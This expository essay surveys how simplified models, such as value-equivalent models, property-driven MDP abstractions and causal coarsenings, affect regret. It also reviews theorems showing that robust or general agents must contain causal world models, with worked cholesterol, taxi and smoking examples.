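*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent* if they produce the same updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions v. They can disagree about everything else. Suppose an action really leads to state A or B with equal probability, and v assigns 2 to A, 4 to B and 3 to C. A model in which the action always leads to C gives the same average value, 3. If the rewards also match, the update is correct, even though the total variation distance between the two predictions is 1, the largest possible.

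This allows simpler models. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that they can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task, which traditional methods may spend effort modelling. Grimm argues that the principle helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

To use the principle, a modeller has to know the rewards, the policies the agent might consider and the functions that will arise during planning. If the chosen set contains every function produced by the repeated updates, the simple model gives each of those policies the correct value. An agent that uses the simple model to choose the best of these policies therefore has no regret relative to one that chooses among them with the true model.

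The guarantee covers only the policies and functions in the chosen sets. Suppose the agent's goals change so that A and C are worth 0 and B is worth 1. The action's next state then has an average value of .5 in reality but 0 in the simple model. Adding this new function to the set would rule the model out. In general, adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of models that qualify.

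### Building a model around one property

A *Markov decision process* is a model in which an agent repeatedly chooses actions, and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues simplify such models while keeping what matters for one stated property (*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

Their main example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. The model has 93 states on a 3-by-3 grid and about 10 million on a 100-by-100 grid. If the property of interest is running out of battery, the method works as follows:

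1. Solve the full model to find the lowest achievable probability of running out of battery from each state.
2. Select the states with, for example, a low probability.
3. Find minimal combinations of conditions that guarantee a state is in this selection. One such combination is that the taxi is at the charging station and has some battery left.
4. Merge states that satisfy the same combinations.

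Whether the passenger is in the taxi does not affect the battery, so the method merges states that differ only in this respect.

Merged states can still behave differently, as the two kinds of medium cholesterol do. Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways to handle this. In the cholesterol case, the first would average the two risks of heart disease, .1 and .8, and record .45. The second would record the whole range from .1 to .8. The third would turn the model into a game in which an opponent picks one of the two detailed states.

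Averaging gives no guarantee about how close its result is to the true value. In one counterexample, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal is .6, but the averaged model gives .5 when states are merged one way and 1 when they are merged another way. The other two methods each produce a best case and a worst case, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the true value always lies between the two cases. The game usually gives the narrower range.

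The method made models much smaller, but its effects on decisions were mixed. The simplest way of merging states kept less than 20 percent of them in 13 of 14 test models. A finer version gave the best policies overall. Still, Schmidt and colleagues rated the policies as good in only 5 of the 14 models, although the range of possible values was narrow in 10.

The first step is a practical problem because solving the full model already gives the best policy for that property, so the simplified model isn't needed to find it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore tried finding the conditions in a small model and reusing them in larger versions. This again left less than 20 percent of the states. Some of the resulting policies were nearly optimal, but the quality was often lower, and some were the worst possible.

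A simplified model that works for one property can be useless for another. For example, a taxi company can't plan a delivery with a model that ignores whether the passenger is aboard.

### Keeping what matters far away

Another approach requires the modeller to know only which parts of a system will be of interest. It divides the variables into those near a detailed variable X and those far from it, and replaces X with a summary f(X) that keeps everything relevant to the far variables. "Far" can mean far in space, in time or in the causal structure. For example, to predict the path of a distant star, an astronomer needs to know its total mass and centre of mass but not how the mass is arranged inside it.

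For prediction, the requirement is that the summary be as informative as the full detail:

P(far variables | f(X)) = P(far variables | X).

Planning requires a stronger condition, because somebody may intervene on X and on some of the far variables as well. Write Y for the far variables they set and Z for the rest. If two detailed values x₁ and x₂ have the same summary, then

P(Z | do(X = x₁), do(Y = y)) = P(Z | do(X = x₂), do(Y = y))

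for every choice of Y and every value y. A driver planning a trip between two distant cities can therefore ignore the exact streets used to leave the first city, as long as the summary includes the highway and the time of joining it. The rest of the journey must not depend on those streets, whichever route the driver takes later.

The condition resembles the rule that causal feature learning uses to merge values of a cause, but it covers many effects and joint interventions. It doesn't involve utilities. If it holds exactly, a planner who uses the summary and cares only about the far variables has no regret, whatever value they place on those variables, because two actions with the same summary have the same effects on them. The planner still needs the detailed model for decisions about nearby variables, such as which streets to take out of the first city.

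Whether a summary qualifies depends on which variables count as far away. In the second version of the cholesterol example, total cholesterol qualifies if heart disease is the only far variable, but not if Disease 1 also counts. A clinic that later becomes interested in Disease 1 will have to measure LDL and HDL separately again.

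## When the task is unknown or may change

A coarse model built for one task can fail when the task changes. In Kinney and Watson's smoking example, pragmatic causal feature learning merges Marlboro with other brands because not smoking is better than either. If the person then finds that they can't quit, the remaining options are Marlboro, with a utility of 1772.0, and other brands, with a utility of 1729.3. The coarse model represents both as "smoker", so it can't distinguish between them. Choosing the wrong brand loses 42.7 units of utility, and choosing by coin toss loses 21.3 on average.

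The loss can be much larger if the original options include the poison, which the method puts in the same class. Someone who picks the poison from that class loses 2,772 units compared with smoking Marlboro.

Keeping the original utility table can prevent the loss, as in Kinney and Watson's simulation. Someone who assumes that both brands affect lifespan as smoking does for the average smoker values Marlboro at 1775.0 and other brands at 1726.4, and still chooses correctly. This works because the brands differ mainly in how much the person likes them. If they differed mainly in their effects on lifespan, the utility table would not help, because the merger would have discarded the information needed to choose.

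### Misstated utilities and several users

The task may also differ from its description. Suppose the smoker forgot to mention that they enjoy smoking, and that this enjoyment is worth 200 units, enough to make Marlboro the best option. Following the coarse model's original advice not to smoke then leads to a regret of about 25. Choosing "smoker" and picking a brand at random leads to an expected regret of about 21.

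Small misstatements don't change the best choice here, because not smoking stays best until the enjoyment is worth more than 175. In general, if the stated utilities are wrong by at most m and the probabilities are right, regret is at most 2m, by the same argument as the 2e bound. But the mistake is easier to correct with the detailed model, because the smoker only has to add 200 to two rows of the utility table and recalculate, whereas the coarse model requires going back to the data and forming new classes.

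A recent method for choosing between computer programs shows both the appeal and the risk of fitting a model to one decision. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs and run each one to see how well it scores, which can take hours. The paper's model estimates which of two programs would score higher without predicting what either will do. After training on 5,000 pairs with known results, it chose correctly in 79.4 percent of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 54.5 percent before training and 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy was 71.5 percent when neither program had appeared in the training data.

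Lee and colleagues also prove that predicting the full outcome first can't beat the best direct choice based on the same information. It can do worse, because a model may use its limited capacity on irrelevant parts of the outcome. In their example, two programs succeed with probabilities .8 and .3. Each also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no results, which are "yes" with probability .1 for the first program and .9 for the second. A model that must assign a single probability to all eleven of a program's results estimates about .16 for the first and .85 for the second, so it always picks the worse program, with a regret of .5.

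However, a model that only picks the likely winner can lead to the wrong choice if the aim changes slightly. Suppose one program always scores .60, while another scores .61 with probability .51 and otherwise 0. The second is more likely to win a comparison, but its average score is .31. Someone who wants a high average score and uses this model would choose the second program, with a regret of .29. A model that predicted the distribution of each program's scores could be used for either aim.

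The same difficulty arises when several users have different aims. The original smoker needs a variable that separates not smoking from smoking either brand, while the one who enjoys smoking needs one that separates Marlboro from the other two options. A variable that serves both has to keep all three options separate, so no coarsening is possible.

With more options, a model could still merge some of them. If there are a thousand options and each of ten users has a different favourite, eleven classes are enough, one for each favourite and one for the rest. But each user with a new favourite adds a class, so a model with enough users ends up distinguishing every option that could be best for someone.

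### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

If serving many tasks requires a detailed model, then an agent's success across many situations should be evidence that it has one. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables. Its utility function stays the same, but the environment changes. Before each decision, the agent learns which intervention, or random mixture of interventions, has altered the system.

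The interventions can affect any variable in the environment, as long as the change depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are fixing LDL at "low" and swapping its high and low values. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects utility directly but has no effect on the variables in the environment that influence utility. A forecaster who bets on the weather meets this condition, and a doctor who changes a patient's health does not.
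- No single decision is best in every possible environment.

Under these assumptions, an observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables can work out the causal model from the agent's choices. The observer mixes two interventions that call for different decisions and finds the mixture at which the agent switches decisions.

The cholesterol model from the first section can illustrate this. Suppose a hospital decides whether to reserve a bed for each patient, which has no effect on the patient's health. Its utility is 1 if it reserves a bed for someone who develops heart disease or reserves none for someone who does not, and 0 otherwise. It should therefore reserve a bed whenever the risk is above .5. An observer who sees only the hospital's decisions can find the risk under do(LDL = high), which is .70, as follows:

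1. Tell the hospital that an intervention will set LDL to high with probability q, and that otherwise a treatment will prevent heart disease. The overall risk is then .70q.
2. Increase q from zero until the hospital starts reserving beds. If it decides optimally, this happens at .70q = .5, when q is about .714.
3. Divide .5 by .714 to get .70.

Setting both LDL and HDL in this way reveals the risk for each of their four combinations. (When a risk is below .5, the observer mixes in an intervention that causes heart disease instead of one that prevents it.) The observer can then find the proportion p of people with high LDL by setting HDL to low and leaving LDL alone. The hospital switches when q is about .893, so the risk is .5 / .893 = .56. With HDL low, the risk is .8 for people with high LDL and .4 for everyone else, so .8p + .4(1 − p) = .56, which gives the correct value, p = .4.

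Richens and Everitt's proof works backwards from utility to its direct causes, then to the causes of those causes. For an agent with zero regret, the proof recovers the causal structure and all the probabilities for every variable that influences utility. The agent's choices therefore contain enough information to predict the effect of any intervention on those variables, and to choose well for any other utility function that depends on them.

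The exceptions have measure zero. For instance, a variable might change the spread of the payoff but not its average. An agent that maximises expected utility would never respond to that variable, so its choices could not reveal the variable's effect.

### How regret limits accuracy

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose regret is at most δ under every allowed intervention. The observer can then recover an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

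| Largest regret the hospital may have | Risk at which it may start reserving beds | Observer's estimate of the true risk of .70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .70 |
| .01 | .495 to .505 | .69 to .71 |
| .05 | .475 to .525 | .67 to .74 |

If the hospital's regret can be as large as 0.4, the hospital may never reserve a bed, even when LDL is certain to be high. The observer then learns little about the effect of LDL.

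Regret also makes weak causal links hard to detect. If the effect of one variable on another is smaller than the error in the estimates, the observer can't tell whether it exists. The method omits such links, so the recovered model may be missing some weak links but contains no false ones. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, Richens and Everitt found that even with agents whose regret was fairly high, the method recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing would.

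They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model can use it to choose well under any of these interventions, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's error. A small error is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret across all these interventions.

Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and an agent has to diagnose the disease after interventions on either one. How often the two occur together generally doesn't show which causes which. Without other information or assumptions that settle the direction, the agent can't have low regret under all the interventions, however it was trained.

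The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents don't receive a description of each intervention and have to notice changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replies in a comment that adapting without being told is harder, so any agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model. The reply is valid, but even fewer real agents will then satisfy the theorem's conditions. The hospital in the example observes nothing about its patients, so it could not adapt unless someone told it what had changed.

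The post's other objection is about the word "model". The theorem shows that an observer can calculate a causal model from the agent's behaviour, using variables the observer chose. It doesn't show that the agent contains a separate component representing those variables, or that the agent consults such a component when deciding. The objection matters for claims about how an agent works, but not for claims about which information it needs to choose well.

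### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

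An observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular state by giving the agent goals that work like bets. The agent has to try the action a fixed number of times, and its first move commits it to predicting that the action will lead to the state either at most k times or more than k times. Suppose P is .7 and there are ten attempts. The chance of at most six successes is .35, and the chance of at most seven is .62. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than six" when k is 6 but on "at most seven" when k is 7. From this switch, the observer can estimate that P is about .7, and more attempts give a finer estimate.

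Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this limit for P = .5.

| Number of subgoals the agent can handle | Succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent | Succeeds at least 10% as often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | .24 | .71 |
| 101 | .07 | .22 |
| 1,001 | .02 | .07 |

So an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But the limit allows large relative errors for rare events. If an event's probability P is .001, n is 101 and δ is .1, the error can be .0047, almost five times P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while knowing almost nothing about a 1-in-1,000 disaster that may matter a great deal to someone with a different utility function.

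Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Two later papers remove some of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the environment's state, and shows that success on far fewer goals is enough. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below ½. Without a restriction like this, an agent that knew nothing about the environment could toss a coin for each bet and succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent.

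In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires low regret only on average over the test goals. The resulting limit on the average error includes a term proportional to the average regret, and longer goals do not reduce this term. Nayebi also shows that even perfect performance on these goals generally doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion.

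### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem implies that an agent with one fixed task in one fixed environment has a causal model. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume that all possible environments are equally likely at the outset. They calculate that an optimal policy for a single reward function then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state, whereas a full model of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

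Richens and colleagues prove a related result about agents that pursue only immediate goals. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, an observer can't place any useful limit on an individual probability. The observer can learn from the agent's choices which action is most likely to bring about a state, but that likelihood could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the 2025 theorem seem unnatural. Few people need an agent that can make an event happen at most seven times in ten attempts, and an agent could be good at many useful tasks without being good at these. However, the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and other goals might also work.

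Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the variables that influence utility. If the hospital cares only about heart disease, its decisions never depend on Disease 1, the other illness that HDL causes. An observer of those decisions can learn how LDL and HDL affect heart disease but nothing about Disease 1. If the hospital later starts treating Disease 1, its past success is no evidence that it will do well. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

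The model an agent needs also depends on how detailed the interventions are. In the second version of the cholesterol example, a total-cholesterol model is enough for the hospital if every intervention sets total cholesterol. If some interventions set LDL and leave HDL alone, the hospital also has to know how common high HDL is. The theorem requires a full causal model because it assumes the agent must succeed under interventions on every variable, so it doesn't rule out a coarser model for an agent that faces only coarser changes.

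Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose the state of the environment consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. An agent that knows how each action changes X and Y jointly can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. The direction matters only when somebody intervenes on one of them directly.

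The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment may be less important. Richens and Everitt expected their result to hold without it, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

### What people remember after learning a task

In *Learning what matters*, Shin and Gerstenberg (2023) tested whether people's causal models favour the information that a task requires. In the first experiment, 482 adults learned which objects turned on a machine. Each object was either a cube or a cylinder, and either dark or light. For most participants, only shape or only colour mattered. Participants saw one object at a time and earned a bonus for correctly predicting whether the machine was on. After the last prediction, they unexpectedly had to pick out the object they had just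 seen from the four possible objects.

If people mainly remember what matters, their mistakes should preserve the relevant feature. For example, someone who has learned that only shape matters should confuse a dark cube with a light cube more often than with a dark cylinder. The table converts the study's regression coefficients into ratios of these two kinds of mistake.

| Condition | Participants | Mistakes that kept the relevant feature, for each one that kept the irrelevant feature | p-value |
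|---|---|---|---|
| 16 predictions, with feedback on the last | 124 | 1.7 | .06 |
| 16 predictions, no feedback on the last | 118 | 2.2 | .01 |
| 2 predictions | 120 | 1.2 | .6 |

The other 120 participants had to attend to both features, because only one of the four objects turned on the machine. As predicted, they showed no clear tendency to remember one feature better than the other.

This evidence is modest because only one of the two longer conditions gave a significant result, and the margins of error are too wide to show that 16 predictions had a stronger effect than two. Participants might also have remembered their last answer, such as "on", and picked an object that matched it.

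The second experiment avoided that problem by asking about something participants had not been predicting. They watched videos of a block sliding down a ramp and stopping at one of four positions. The colours of the block and the ramp indicated how much friction each produced. For 240 of the 359 participants, the finish line was between the second and third positions, and either the block alone or the ramp alone determined whether the block crossed it. Participants first predicted whether the block would cross the line. Then, in a surprise test, they predicted exactly where it would stop.

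After 16 predictions, the relevant colour influenced these answers more than the irrelevant one. When the correct position was next to the finish line, about 90 percent of mistakes were on the correct side of the line. The researchers had expected no such pattern after only four predictions, but 73 percent of mistakes were on the correct side then too.

For the remaining 119 participants, the finish line was between the third and fourth positions. When a block stopped at the second position, these participants mistook it for the third more often than the first, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Because the videos were otherwise essentially the same, with the blocks moving in the same way, this is the study's best evidence that the task affected what people learned. One prediction failed, because when the correct position was the third, 59 percent of mistakes favoured the second over the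 fourth, too few to rule out chance.

The participants had kept some information that the task made unnecessary. With the finish line after the third position, someone who knew only that a block would fall short would have to guess among three positions and be right a third of the time. Participants were right about 51 percent of the time in these cases, and 81 percent of the time when the block crossed the line, which left only one possible position.

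### Explaining a trained neural network

Some simplified models are meant to explain how a system works, such as a small causal model of what happens inside a trained neural network. The model can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the network produces it, so good decisions based on those predictions can't establish that the explanation is right. To test the explanation, researchers have to intervene on the network's internal activity and compare the effects with those the model predicts. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers found an internal representation of the board, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed as if the pieces had moved. This worked even for board positions unlike those in the training data. But Richens and colleagues caution that researchers in such studies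 often train a separate tool to translate the network's activity into states of the board, which can make it unclear whether the model they find is in the network, in the tool or partly in both.
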